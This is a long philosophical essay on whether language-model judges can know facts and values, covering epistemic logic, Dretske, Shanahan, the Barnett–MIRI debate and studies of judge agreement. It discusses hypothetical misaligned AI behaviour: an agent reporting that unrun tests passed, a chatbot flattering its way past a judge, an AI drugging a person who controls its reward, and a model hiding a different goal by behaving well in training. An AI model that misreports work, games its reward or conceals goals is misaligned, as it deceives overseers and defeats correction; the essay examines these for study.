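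Recognition fails badly when facts change. Davidson and colleagues retrained their models on sentences that replaced the old cure with a new one. The models soon named only the new cure, but when asked to verify each, they often accepted both. None of the training sentences included the fact that the old answer was now wrong, and real news reports often omit this too. Current models show a weaker form of the same problem with the American pop charts. When GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 judged whether a song held a certain chart position in a given week, they were worse at rejecting songs that had held it the week before or after than at rejecting other songs from the top ten.

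If Australia moved its capital, a language model trained on the news might approve both Canberra and the new city when judging answers, but name only the new city when asked for the capital.

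## Information, ability and the denial that language models know

Suppose that Australia moved its capital to Sydney last week. A language model judge whose training ended last year would still approve the answer "Canberra", and its internal state would be the same as if the capital had not moved. Computer scientists have a definition of knowledge that does not mention belief and depends on whether a system could be in the same internal state if the facts were different. Some philosophers also start from information or ability instead of human belief, while others hold that language models know nothing.

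### What a judge's internal state rules out

In the 1980s, computer scientists who designed networks of processors wanted to describe what each processor knew about the rest of the system. Fagin, Halpern and Vardi (1986), in *What Can Machines Know?*, treat a system as an environment plus several components, each with an internal state. A component knows a fact if the fact is true in every possible state of the whole system in which that component's own state is the same. Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and common knowledge in a distributed environment*, give a more general version. A component knows P in situation s if and only if

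P is true in every situation s′ in R for which v(s′) = v(s).

R is the set of situations that count as possible. v(s) is the component's "view" in situation s, meaning whatever part of its state or history the definition uses.

For example, a judge has to decide whether a programming agent has finished its work. The agent's report ends with the claim that all 40 tests passed. In one situation the agent ran the tests and they passed. In another it wrote the same report without running them, and three would have failed. The judge reads the same text with the same weights, so its internal state is the same in both situations, although the report is true only in the first. The judge therefore does not know that the report is true even in the first situation, however confident its verdict. If the prompt also included a log written by the test program, the judge's state would differ between the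 two situations, and it could know.

The result depends on which situations we put in R. Here is how the answer changes for the claim that Canberra is the capital of Australia:

| Situations counted | Does the judge know? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Only those in which Canberra is the capital | Yes | The claim is false in none of them |
| Also those in which Australia chose another city from the start | Yes | The training text, and therefore the weights, would have been different |
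| Also those in which the capital moved after training | No | The weights and the prompt would be the same |
| Also those in which all the training text was wrong about the capital | No | The weights and the prompt would be the same |

The definition in the first row is far too easy to satisfy. As Halpern and Moses point out, a processor whose view never changes still knows every fact that is true in every situation in R. Even a brick, whose view never changes, would know that Australia's capital is Canberra if R contained no situation with a different capital. An engineer can determine R for a network by working out what the protocol and the cables allow. For a language model, R would have to cover all the ways its sources might have misled it, and nobody has a list of those.

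Whether a model can distinguish the right answer from the wrong one also depends on the choice of view. In the bus example, Gemma 2 gave "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group" the same P(True), though a probe could tell them apart from the model's hidden state. Gemma 2 can therefore distinguish the two answers if the view is the hidden state, but not if it is only the probability behind the verdict.

The definition gives a very odd result in mathematics. The product of 347 and 28 is 9,716 in every situation, so every judge knows this, including one that has just marked 9,716 wrong. Halpern and Moses accept such consequences, and their definition does not require a processor to be aware of anything or compute anything in order to know it. Fagin and colleagues call this notion of knowledge external, because it helps designers reason about a system but the component itself cannot use it to answer questions.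 It does set an upper limit on what a judge can tell. If the judge's complete history is the same whether the agent's report is true or false, no better prompt for the reasoning step will let the judge tell which it is.

A later definition takes computation into account again. In *Dealing With Logical Omniscience*, an agent has an algorithm that returns "Yes" to a claim it can compute to be true, "No" to one it can compute to be false, and "?" otherwise. The agent knows the claims that get a "Yes". Such an agent seems much like a judge, but the most useful algorithms of this kind are sound, which means among other things that a "Yes" is never wrong. No real judge meets that standard. *Probabilistic Algorithmic Knowledge* notes that such an agent can know one claim, and know that it implies a second, without knowing the second. Llama 3 did something similar when it accepted that platypuses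 lay eggs and that mammals don't, but still called platypuses mammals.

### Belief caused by information

In *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981), Fred Dretske also treats knowledge as a matter of excluding alternatives, but he keeps the belief condition. On his account, someone knows that P if the information that P causes their belief that P. A signal carries the information that P if the probability of P, given the signal and the background conditions, is 1. If a doorbell rings only when someone presses the button, its ringing carries the information that someone is pressing the button. A person who believes this because they hear the bell knows it.

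On this account, the judge that marks 9,716 wrong does not know the product, because it does not believe the correct answer. A judge also does not know that the tests passed if it has the log in its prompt but approves the report because of the report's confident tone. This second judge has the information and the correct belief, but the information did not cause the belief.

Dretske's requirement of a probability of 1 is strict. When Qwen3-14B graded answers about solar cells, about a third of its approvals were wrong. Whatever led it to approve an answer usually did not guarantee that the answer was correct, so most of its correct approvals were probably not knowledge in Dretske's sense. He set the standard this high because anything less allows information to be lost as it passes from one source to another. Suppose that a fact reaches a judge through five steps, from an event to a witness,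 a newspaper, a web page, the model's weights and finally the verdict. If each step independently preserves the truth 95 per cent of the time, all five do so only 77 per cent of the time. A language model has some protection against this because it learns from many texts, so one newspaper's error matters little if a thousand others reported the story correctly.

Dretske treated the background conditions as fixed to avoid the conclusion that we know almost nothing. The doorbell's wiring could be faulty, but if that isn't a serious possibility, the ringing still carries the information. This brings back the problem of choosing R. For a model that judges outputs, someone has to decide whether it is a serious possibility that a country has changed its capital since last year.

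### Knowledge as the ability to perform tasks

The philosopher L. A. Paul starts from what a system can do. She and the cognitive scientist Ilker Yildirim granted language models "instrumental knowledge", which consists of certain abilities, and contrasted it with the "worldly" knowledge that people have. Her account from January 2026 can be put in four steps:

1. Knowledge is information that guides action.
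2. A language model acts by producing tokens, and next-token prediction is the instrument it uses to perform tasks such as translation. Grading would be another.
3. A state that carries information and guides the use of this instrument is an instrumental belief. The model does not have to feel convinced of anything.
4. Reliable use of the instrument supplies the justification, much as a reliable process does for reliabilists.

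Paul excludes thermostats, which might seem to qualify because the state of a thermostat's sensor carries information about the room and turns the heating on. The second step gives a good reason to exclude them, since a thermostat has a single fixed response and no instrument that it can use for different tasks. A language model, by contrast, can use the same method of producing text to name Australia's capital, correct an essay that gets it wrong or suggest a flight there.

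Yildirim and Paul also think a model could recover some worldly knowledge, to the extent that it has a structured model of the world. They suggest that this involves a trade-off between modelling the world and meeting the demands of the task. For instance, a judge that compares one-word answers with an answer key doesn't need to know any geography, but one that checks a travel itinerary probably does.

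Instrumental knowledge is relative to a task, and a judge can be called reliable at a task only if the task has a standard of success. Checking multiplication and marking strictly by a key both have one, but "Rate this summary from 1 to 5" has none until someone says whose ratings count. In Narayanan's experiment, the same ratings from the judge matched experts' ratings fairly well and crowdworkers' very poorly. Grading is therefore a family of tasks, and a judge can have instrumental knowledge of some but not others. A developer who claims this knowledge for a judge has to say which tasks the claim covers.

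An account based on ability also has to deal with success by rote. In *Machine understanding*, Chen, Grimm and colleagues (2026) imagine two programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. One looks up past observations in a table and gets 83 per cent of a test right. The other calculates the distance as ½gt², where g is the acceleration due to gravity and t is the time, and gets only 76 per cent because the formula ignores air resistance. The first program scores higher, but many people would say that the second has the better grasp of falling objects. Paul could reply that reliability should cover times that are not in the table. We could also look inside the programs to see how they produce their answers.

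### Tacit knowledge

Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, looks at the internal workings of the models, using an account of tacit knowledge that the philosopher Martin Davies published in 1990. Davies wanted something between explicit knowledge and mere conformity to a rule. An old-fashioned expert system has explicit knowledge, because it looks up facts that programmers wrote into a database. Conformity requires only the right behaviour, which makes it too easy to meet. A network that tells cats from dogs, for example, may conform equally well to a rule about ears and a rule about pupils. When a system has tacit knowledge of a rule, something inside it corresponds to the rule and guides what it does, even though the rule is not written down anywhere in the system.

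Davies set three constraints. Budding illustrates them with a small network that names the city where a landmark stands.

1. Semantic description: the inputs and outputs have to represent something, as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "Paris" do.
2. Causal systematicity: inputs that concern the same fact have to reach their outputs through a common mechanism. A network that had memorised every prompt about the Eiffel Tower separately would fail, even if it gave all the same answers.
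3. Syntactic structure: those inputs have to share a physical property that sends them to the common mechanism, such as a pattern of activity that occurs whenever the Eiffel Tower comes up.

Davies thought that neural networks fail the third constraint, because a network may represent "coffee" differently in "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee", with no single pattern common to both. Budding replaces this constraint with a weaker one, which requires only that inputs with similar meanings have representations that lie close together. The network will then tend to process them in the same way.

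She may concede more than she has to. Many language models start by giving "coffee" the same string of numbers in both phrases and only mix in the context at later layers, so inputs that share a word do share a property. The weaker constraint is also problematic because closeness is a loose guide to meaning. "Canberra" and "Sydney" presumably lie close together, since they occur in similar texts, but a model that judges answers about Australia's capital has to treat them differently.

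Her evidence for the second constraint comes from experiments by Meng and colleagues on early models such as GPT-J. They disrupted a model's internal activity until it lost the right answer, then restored the activity piece by piece to see which parts brought the answer back. They also rewrote what seemed to be stored facts, including in the edit Chalmers discusses, which made the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edits usually carried over to paraphrases and left unrelated facts unchanged. We would expect this if one mechanism served all the sentences about the tower's location. If each sentence had its own mechanism, the edit would have changed only one of them.

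Budding calls this evidence preliminary. A later study by Hase and colleagues found that edits elsewhere in the network worked about as well, so the first step may not show where the fact is stored. The Eiffel Tower edit also had no effect when the prompt began with Rome, so the common mechanism covers fewer sentences than a person's knowledge would. Budding also leaves open whether tacit knowledge counts as knowledge in any stronger sense.

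The same method could show whether a judge relies on the same facts when it grades answers as when it gives them. Researchers could edit a model so that it names Sydney as Australia's capital, then ask it to grade "Sydney" and "Canberra" as answers. If the model's own answer changed but its verdicts did not, answering and grading would depend on different mechanisms. That might explain why some models answer a question correctly and then approve a wrong answer to it.

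### The argument that a language model only predicts sequences

Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, denies that a bare language model really knows anything. By a bare model he means the network and its weights, without the software around them. If someone asks which country is south of Rwanda and the model returns "Burundi", he says that the question it has really answered is which words are likely to come next in human text. His argument goes roughly like this:

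1. At a fundamental level, all a bare model does is predict sequences of tokens.
2. Some of the sequences state facts, but their relationship to truth is apparent only to people. They are not special to the model.
3. The model has nothing to check its words against, either in the world or among other speakers.
4. Nothing can have beliefs about the world unless it can update them in the light of evidence from the world.
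5. So a bare model has no such beliefs, and it does not know that Burundi is south of Rwanda.

He allows that the model may know which words tend to follow which, but this is different from knowing that something is true. A model may know that "little" follows "Twinkle, twinkle", but "twinkle twinkle little" isn't a claim that anyone could know to be true.

The first premise is true in a sense, but it does not limit what the model can do while predicting, as Millière and Buckner argue in describing the redescription fallacy. In *On eavesdropping octopuses and stochastic parrots*, Gomes and Shyam (2024) make a related argument that next-token prediction is a way of learning which strings of words belong to a language, and that it implies nothing about what the model then uses the language for. This answers the slogan, but it doesn't show that the model learns which sentences are true, since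 false sentences such as "Sydney is the capital of Australia" also belong to English.

Shanahan goes too far on the second premise. He says that a model's internal mechanisms, whatever they are, "cannot in themselves be sensitive to the truth" of the sequences it predicts. But a mechanism that multiplies 347 by 28 to predict the next token is sensitive to whether 9,716 is the right answer. He could fairly say that pretraining rewards truth only where people tend to write the truth.

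He thinks that further training changes little, because the result is still a model of human text, slightly skewed towards what raters approve of. That may describe a chatbot trained on ratings, but it doesn't fit the judges that Whitehouse and colleagues trained. Those judges were rewarded for matching a correct label, so they had to predict which answers were right. We can still say that they predict tokens, but only in a sense that applies to anything that produces text.

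Shanahan himself makes an exception to the third premise that matters for judges. Logic does not depend on what the sentences are about. If all squirgles are splonky and Gilfred is a squirgle, then Gilfred is splonky, whatever those words mean. A judge can therefore check a proof without any contact with the world. Shanahan's worry about reasoning is that a model may be imitating valid arguments and could make a mistake at any step. He trusts a theorem prover because each step of its computation corresponds to a step of logic.

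Krzanowski and Lipińska (2026) make a more sweeping denial in *The Epistemological AI Turn*. They argue that attributing human-like knowledge to language models is a category mistake, mainly because belief is a mental state and machines have no mental states. This argument is unlikely to persuade anyone who disagrees, because whether machines can have mental states is the point in dispute. They also acknowledge that reliabilism leaves open the possibility of knowledge in machines.

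### The argument that tools know nothing

*LLMs don’t know anything* (Goddu, Noë and Thompson, 2024) is a short letter replying to Yildirim and Paul. It makes two separate arguments, one about agency and one about causes.

According to the first, language models are tools, and tools have no tasks of their own. On this view, a map "does not know the way home" and an abacus is no good at arithmetic. The people who make and use these things have the knowledge. Likewise, a language model does nothing itself when we use it for our tasks, and something that does nothing can't know anything.

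The comparison between a language model and a map relies on two senses of "model". A map represents a landscape but does nothing until somebody reads it. A language model represents patterns in text, but it is also a machine that runs. When it is used as a judge, it produces a verdict on an answer that is new to it, without a person carrying out the steps.

Serving other people's purposes doesn't rule out knowledge either. Customs officers train a sniffer dog and decide what it should look for, and the dog still knows which suitcase the drugs are in. Goddu and colleagues could reply that a dog also has purposes of its own, such as getting food, and that a language model has none. The real disagreement seems to be over whether only something with its own purposes can know anything. Their argument needs that premise, but the letter does little to support it.

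The second argument is stronger. If coloured lights appeared on a wall in the order green, yellow, red, over and over, you could predict the next colour without knowing that a traffic light outside produced them, or what would make them stop. Goddu and colleagues conclude that no amount of prediction can give a system the idea of making something happen, which people develop by acting and by watching others act. They also object to the name "instrumental knowledge", because psychologists normally use it for what an animal learns from the results of its actions, which is a different ability from guessing what comes next.

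Watching a sequence is often not enough to find out what causes it. But a language model's training text also contains explanations of causes and reports of experiments. Most people who know that smoking causes lung cancer learned it from such reports and have never run a trial.

Training by reward also involves more than prediction. When developers train a judge this way, its verdict affects the reward, and the reward changes its weights. This is closer to an animal learning from the results of its actions than to a person learning only by watching, though the judge learns only what earns reward.

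Even if prediction can't provide any understanding of causes, a system might still know many facts. A person can know that Canberra is the capital of Australia without knowing how it became the capital. Causes matter more when a judge has to assess advice. In Arunkumar's study, GPT-6 Luna was good at judging whether acting on an explanation would get a request approved, which is a question about what would change the outcome. The rules in that study were exact, so the result doesn't show that Luna understands causes in the physical world. But it is hard to reconcile with the claim that language models know nothing about causes.

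### Whether text can connect a model to the world

Shanahan, like Goddu and colleagues, objects that a language model has no direct contact with the things it writes about. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller illustrated this objection with a story about two people stranded on separate islands who send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns to predict their replies. Bender and Koller say the octopus will never grasp what the words mean, because it has never been to the surface.

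Gomes and Shyam answer that people are often in the octopus's position. Nobody sees a quark, and physicists learn about quarks from numbers and graphs on a screen. Gomes and Shyam borrow an argument from the philosopher Alexander Bird, who holds that evidence is any knowledge that supports an inference to further knowledge. Tycho Brahe observed the planets, and Kepler inferred from the observations that planets move in ellipses. Newton then used Kepler's result as evidence to infer a law of force, without having to repeat Brahe's observations. Bird remembers that lead melts at about 327.5°C but not the experience that taught him this.

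On this view, text written by people who dealt with the world carries knowledge about it, and a system can acquire that knowledge from the text. Gomes and Shyam mention a model trained only on lists of moves from the game Othello, without a board or the rules. It made legal moves 99.99 per cent of the time, compared with 6.71 per cent before training. Researchers found something like a map of the board in its internal activity, and altering the map affected its moves. But a list of Othello moves completely determines the position, whereas ordinary text leaves out most of what happens in the world.

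One part of the argument that AI systems have knowledge would also imply that thermometers have it. People have used the output of AI systems as evidence, for instance about protein folding. Since evidence is knowledge, the argument goes, the output was knowledge too, and the systems have it. But doctors use thermometer readings as evidence in the same way, and only the doctor then knows that the patient has a fever.

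Their more modest claim, that knowing about the world doesn't require direct contact with it, is convincing. How much the octopus could learn would depend on what the islanders wrote about. It might know a lot about the islands after years of detailed messages about them, but almost nothing after years of greetings. A judge has read a great deal about Canberra but nothing about whether an agent ran its tests this morning, so lack of contact is a serious obstacle to knowing about the tests.

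Gomes and Shyam limit their argument to knowledge that can be put into sentences. They concede that language models lack some practical knowledge, such as how to ride a bicycle. So their argument could support the claim that a judge knows an answer is correct, but it does little to settle whether the judge knows how to grade.

### Judges that search, calculate or run tests

Many objections to the claim that a language model alone has knowledge apply less clearly to a judge with tools. Chen, Grimm and colleagues recommend specifying whether a claim is about a trained model alone, a trained model with access to tools, or the model and its tools considered as one unit.

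Shanahan makes a similar distinction. He says he is not arguing that a system built around a language model could never have beliefs. If a judge can look things up, his first two premises describe one of its components, and the third is false of the system as a whole. He still hesitates in such cases, because a person who looks up Burundi in Wikipedia does so as a member of a community that shares a world, and the system does not belong to such a community. This is a good reason to doubt that the system's mental life resembles ours, but it seems a poor reason to deny that the system can find out which country is south of Rwanda.

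Some tools provide closer contact than others. A search engine returns more text, which may repeat an error the judge already has in its weights. When a judge runs a program's tests, the program itself produces the result. The judge's state then depends on whether the tests pass, so it can distinguish the two situations that the agent's report left open. Shanahan raises a related problem about images, where a model may say a photograph shows a dog because there is a kennel in it. He thinks talk of belief would be less problematic if a system checked its guesses about an image and further training then corrected its mistakes.

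A judge that can run code can change one line, run the program again and see the effect. This gives it some of the experience of making a difference that Goddu and colleagues say prediction lacks, although the judge usually retains none of it afterwards because its weights stay the same. Giving a judge tools does not answer their argument about agency, since they would presumably say that a tool that operates other tools is still a tool.

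It can also be unclear whether the knowledge belongs to the judge. Halpern and Moses say that a group has distributed knowledge of whatever follows from its members' combined views. Suppose the agent reports that all its tests passed, but the test program records three failures. Before the judge sees the record, the judge has the claim and the test program has the result. Together they have distributed knowledge that the claim is false, though neither knows it alone. Once the judge sees the record, it can know this itself. If a developer later removes the test program, the judge will again have to rely on the agent's word.

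## Judging what is good: knowledge of values and knowledge of approval

Developers often ask judges questions like which of two answers is more considerate or less harmful. A judge can run code to find out whether it works, but it has no tool for checking whether a reply is kind. Suppose a man tells a chatbot that he is about to quit his job to live off his first novel, and pastes in a weak opening chapter. One reply praises the chapter warmly. The other gently says that it needs a lot of work and suggests keeping the job for now. The judge prefers the candid reply.

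### What could make the verdict true

There are at least three things the judge might know:

- that a particular group of raters would approve of the candid reply;
- that the candid reply fits a written principle, such as "choose the more honest response";
- that the candid reply is in fact better.

A developer can check the claim about raters by asking them. The claim about the principle is true if the reply does what the principle requires. This is easy to check for a rule against swearing and harder for one about being "supportive". Neither claim establishes which reply is better. Hurried raters might prefer the praise, and the praise might fit a principle about encouraging users, even if it leads the man to lose his savings.

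Philosophers disagree about what would make the candid reply better. The question belongs to metaethics, the study of what moral claims mean and what makes them true. Moral realists hold that there are moral facts that don't depend on what anyone thinks, so the judge could be right when every rater is wrong. Relativists hold that moral claims are true only relative to the standards of a culture or a person. This brings goodness closer to approval, but flattery that a culture's members enjoy can still violate its standards.

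Expressivists hold that calling something good expresses an attitude, such as approval, rather than describing a fact. Many of them still speak of moral truth and moral knowledge, but they think that saying "it is true that candour was better" mostly repeats the endorsement of candour. A judge with no attitudes would have no endorsement to express, so it could use "good" only in what the philosopher R. M. Hare called an inverted-commas sense, to mean what people call good. Its knowledge would then be about what people approve of.

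Research on aligning AI with human values rarely distinguishes between these claims. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, reviewed 94 papers and found that 79 per cent neither defined nor described values. Of the 94 papers, 82 per cent used preferences in place of values, 9 per cent based values on principles, and 91 per cent did not mention whose values a model should follow. The reviewers worry that as judges replace human raters, people will have fewer ways to contest the values that developers build into models.

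The figure for preferences may be too high for the field. Smart and colleagues chose from papers that cite four well-known works, all about training models on human feedback, so those papers would naturally discuss preferences. The reviewers also had trouble agreeing on whether a paper defined values at all, giving the same answer 75 per cent of the time, with an average κ of only 0.22. Still, a paper that uses preferences as a stand-in for values assumes that what raters approve of is good, or nearly so, and a realist would want an argument for that.

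### Whether GPT-4 could specify human values

Writers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI, had long stressed how hard it is to state what people want. In Eliezer Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, someone who wants to save their mother from a burning building wishes for her to be farther from its centre, and a wish-granting device could satisfy this by hurling her out. *Complexity of value*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, makes the general claim that an AI would need to contain a large amount of information about what is right if it had to do the right thing without learning anything more from people.

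In 2023, Matthew Barnett argued that GPT-4 should change minds about this. His argument can be put as follows:

1. MIRI held that it would be hard to specify a function that separates good outcomes from bad ones about as well as an ordinary person does.
2. GPT-4 can say openly which outcomes are good, about as well as an average person.
3. Developers can ask such a model about an outcome and use its answers as the function.
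4. So specifying human values is easier than MIRI had argued.

A model that developers use in this way is a judge. Barnett stressed that it has to answer openly, because a model might understand human values and still lie about them or say nothing. He also wrote that he was not claiming GPT-4 cares about good outcomes.

Yudkowsky replied that he had never expected an advanced AI to have trouble predicting what people approve of. He thought the hard part was getting it to want the right things, and that good predictions helped with that about as much as smooth ball bearings help build a perpetual motion machine. Nate Soares pointed to an old paper in which he had warned that a machine could understand its designers' intentions without acting on them. Rob Bensinger accepted that an explicit function differs from mere understanding, but said MIRI had never expected such a function to solve much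 of the problem.

Barnett answered that they were rebutting claims he had not made, since he was writing about specifying values, not about getting an AI to understand or care about them. He had some evidence that MIRI once thought specification important. According to a page he attributed to Yudkowsky, having a function that takes a physical description of the universe and returns our true notion of value would probably solve the whole problem. But that function would capture value "in all its glory", which is much more than an average person could tell you.

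The two sides partly meant different things by "human values." The term can mean what people say when asked what they value or what they would do in some situation. GPT-4 can supply such answers, as can an ordinary person. It can also mean what people would want if they knew more and had thought about it for much longer, which Yudkowsky calls coherent extrapolated volition. Working that out would take new moral thinking, perhaps as difficult as new science. Barnett's claim about GPT-4 is plausible in the first sense, but MIRI's most ambitious goal requires the second. Barnett replied that MIRI itself had recommended starting with AI systems for limited tasks, such as curing cancer without harming the patients, and everyday judgement may be enough for those.

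Another objection applies even to limited tasks. People trained GPT-4 partly by rewarding answers they liked, so its verdicts may track what people like rather than what is good. Approval can be a good proxy for quality until a system is optimised for it. Suppose developers use the judge of the two replies to train a chatbot. The chatbot becomes more candid at first, but later it may learn to write "I'll be honest with you, this is the best first chapter I've read in years", which the judge rates as candid although it flatters the man as much as the original praise did. The judge could match an average person on ordinary replies and still fail on replies from a chatbot trained to score well with it.

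Yudkowsky made the related point in 2024 that nobody can connect an AI directly to a function, because the function has to exist physically, for instance as a person who presses a button. An AI that learns what controls the button may learn to drug the person. Barnett was more hopeful that supervisors could stay in control, partly because evaluating work is usually easier than producing it. The evidence about judges only partly supports his view, because models can recognise some facts they can't recall but grade answers badly when they can't solve the question themselves.

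Barnett's conclusion still holds in a limited form. GPT-4 made it much easier to get a usable statement of everyday moral opinion, but that statement becomes unreliable when a model is trained against it.

### Knowing what is good and being moved by it

Bensinger explained the gap between knowing and caring by saying that reality "bites back" against false beliefs but not against wrong preferences. A model that misunderstands biology will make bad predictions, and the same faults in its reasoning will probably hurt its predictions on other subjects. But a model that is indifferent to human welfare can predict as well as one that cares about it. One commenter objected that developers can penalise bad preferences in training too. Bensinger replied that training can't distinguish a model that has the intended goal from one that has a different goal and expects to achieve it by behaving well.

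A judge that developers use only to supply reward has to apply the standard and report the result faithfully, which is a narrower disposition than loving the good or caring about the man and his novel. A cynical examiner who takes no bribes can mark medical ethics papers correctly and still ignore every rule in them when treating patients. But the judge can't be entirely indifferent to the task, since a judge that knew which reply was better and reported the other would be useless.

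Some philosophers deny that the examiner could exist as described. They think anyone who sincerely judges an act to be right is at least slightly moved to do it, so the examiner knows only what other people count as right. Expressivists have reason to agree. This hardly matters for supplying reward, because the examiner would give the same marks either way.

The chatbot trained on those marks might come to care about its users, or it might only pursue high scores. Either motive could produce the candid reply during training. MIRI's worry is mainly about the chatbot, and a more knowledgeable judge would not remove that worry.

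### Feedback from written principles

Developers can tell a judge what standard to apply by writing it down. In Constitutional AI, a method that Anthropic introduced in 2022, they start with a list of principles. A model drafts answers, criticises them against a principle and rewrites them, and the developers train it on the rewritten answers. Next, a model compares pairs of answers and picks the one in each pair that better fits a principle. The developers train a reward model on these choices, as they would on people's choices, and use its scores in further training.

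The judge in this procedure has to know whether an answer fits the principle, which is hard when the principle is vague. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) quotes Anthropic's researchers, who tested the very general principle of doing what is good for humanity. They admitted that it leaves the interpretation to the AI, and that the interpretation will depend on culture, language and era. The paper recommends adding human decisions about particular cases to help the AI interpret such principles, much as earlier rulings help a court interpret a law.

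*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) reports that three models often disagreed when they checked 5,000 responses against OpenAI's published specification of how its models should behave. Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1 per cent of the responses as problematic, Gemini 2.5 Pro 36.5 per cent and o3 35.5 per cent. Each pair of judges agreed on 68 to 77 per cent of responses, and agreement among all three, corrected for chance, was 0.42. The researchers found that most disagreements came from different readings of the principles, not from carelessness. For example, the judges disagreed about whether a response that deliberately gives only some of the facts breaks the requirement to be factual.

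More detailed rules help make judgments consistent. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) used 5,000 scenarios to test two remedies borrowed from law: rewriting ambiguous rules and telling the judge how to interpret them. Both significantly improved consistency across a panel of interpreters.

Berlin and Swanda (2026), in *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, went further at the technology company Cisco. Their definition of harassment runs to more than 300 lines, with decision rules, exclusions and worked examples. They gave three people and three models the same long definitions and counted how often each trio failed to agree unanimously on whether a user intended harm:

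| Category | Three people, per 1,000 conversations | Three models, per 1,000 conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 43.4 | 37.9 |
| Non-violent crime | 301.0 | 84.2 |
| Hate speech | 23.0 | 13.5 |

The test used 392 conversations, so the difference for harassment is about two conversations. The difference for non-violent crime is much too large to dismiss. Berlin and Swanda found that people often put a conversation in a neighbouring category instead of applying the definition they were given. On a larger collection of real conversations, replacing a one-paragraph definition with the full document cut disagreement between models by a factor of up to 57.

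These results are good evidence that models can know whether a conversation fits a sufficiently detailed definition, but little evidence about whether the definition is right. Berlin and Swanda leave decisions about the definition to people. Someone at Cisco had to decide when criticism of a public figure becomes harassment, and another company could decide the opposite and get equally consistent labels.

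### Agreement with people who disagree

Judges also agree fairly well with people applying the same rubric. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a test for undesirable dynamics in AI behaviour, a judge agreed with six annotators 86.7 per cent of the time about whether a response broke a given rule. The κ for this agreement was 0.71, within 0.05 of the κ among the annotators themselves.

An average like this can hide large differences between criteria. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) had three models apply seven criteria to replies to users showing signs of psychosis, such as whether a reply validates a delusion. Agreement with the human consensus averaged 0.66 but ranged from 0.34 for one model on one criterion to 1.00 for another.

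A consensus can be a misleading standard when people reasonably disagree. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) points out that raters usually have to pick one answer even if they think two are reasonable. Suppose ten people rate a sarcastic comment. Four think it is clearly toxic, and six think either label would be fair but pick "not toxic" when forced to choose. The majority label is then "not toxic", so a judge that answers "toxic" is marked wrong, even though all ten raters accept that answer and only six accept "not toxic".

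Guerdan and colleagues compared five commercial models as judges of toxicity. The judge ranked best by the usual method performed 34 per cent worse than the one they selected after allowing for such cases. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) reports a similar problem in software tasks, where judges often appeared to match or surpass people when compared with pooled human labels.

The same caution applies to the best recent evidence for Barnett's claim about average people. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) had people and models judge 500 short moral scenarios. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 matched the majority of three annotators 88 to 89 per cent of the time. Any two annotators agreed 88.1 per cent of the time, so the models seem level with people.

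But a majority is easier to match than a single person. If all three annotators agreed on a share u of the scenarios, then u + (1 − u)/3 = 0.881, because one pair in three still agrees when the vote is split. That makes u about 0.82, and the average annotator matched the majority about 94 per cent of the time. This figure is too high for a fair comparison with the models, since each annotator helped to form the majority, so a fair benchmark lies somewhere between 88.1 and 94 per cent. All the annotators also had a broadly Central European background, so the study can't show how well models match people elsewhere.

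Machidon and colleagues also asked annotators and models for their reasons. In one scenario, someone who should pay at a toll booth offers the excuse "No because I stole this car." The annotators and models all rejected the excuse, but two of the three annotators said it was irrelevant to the duty to pay, while every model labelled it morally wrong. For everyday moral scenarios, the researchers measured the overlap between two sets of reasons as the number of shared reasons divided by the number that appeared in either set. The overlap averaged 0.42 between annotators, 0.35 between annotators and models, and 0.69 between the leading models.

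People's reasons evidently vary a lot, so the gap between people and models is smaller than the title suggests. The models' stated reasons also may not have produced their verdicts. Even so, the toll-booth case shows that a judge can reach the approved verdict without seeing why the excuse fails, and such a judge is less likely to get the next case right.

For this reason, several philosophers want tests that assess more than verdicts. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar argue that existing evaluations may not adequately assess moral reasoning. According to the University of Alabama at Birmingham, its philosopher Joshua May and co-authors from Google DeepMind and elsewhere make a similar case in *Nature*. They think evidence of moral competence matters before anyone relies on a model to allocate transplant organs, because competence is probably the best sign that the model will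 perform reliably in untested cases.

### Taking a judge's word for it

Suppose the would-be novelist's sister reads both replies, can't decide between them, and accepts the judge's verdict that candour was better. Philosophers disagree about whether people can learn moral truths this way. Alison Hills gives the example of Eleanor, who enjoys eating meat, hears from a trustworthy friend that it is wrong, and believes it without further thought. Hills allows that Eleanor may know that eating meat is wrong, but denies that she understands why.

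The sister might gain knowledge even if the judge has none. *The Inconsistency Critique* (2026) uses a distinction from the philosophers Edward Craig and Miranda Fricker between informants, whose word we take, and mere sources of information, such as thermometers. A mere source can still give the sister knowledge if it reliably indicates which reply is better and she has good reason to trust it.

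Good reason to trust a moral judge is hard to find. We can test a thermometer in melting ice, but we usually test a moral judge by comparing its verdicts with people's opinions, which measures how well it predicts approval. For a relativist that may be enough, provided those people share the sister's standards. A realist can reply that opinions are good evidence in easy cases, since nearly everyone is right that torturing a cat is wrong, and that a judge with a good record there deserves some trust elsewhere. But the sister is asking about a hard case, where people disagree and the judge's record is weakest as evidence.

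According to Hills, understanding requires not only a correct verdict but also a grasp of the reasons for it and the ability to apply them to similar cases. A bare score gives the sister no reasons. A written explanation might help her if she can see for herself that it is right, but a wrong one may leave her worse off. For example, someone who learns from a judge that the toll-booth excuse fails because theft is wrong will have no answer to a driver who says "No, because I like this car", an equally irrelevant excuse that involves no theft.

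Whether the judge could have moral understanding is a separate question. *Artificial Persons* (2026) cites Semler's argument that AI systems may have moral concepts, understand them and respond to moral reasons. The sister's understanding doesn't depend on the answer, because she could also get that understanding from a book.

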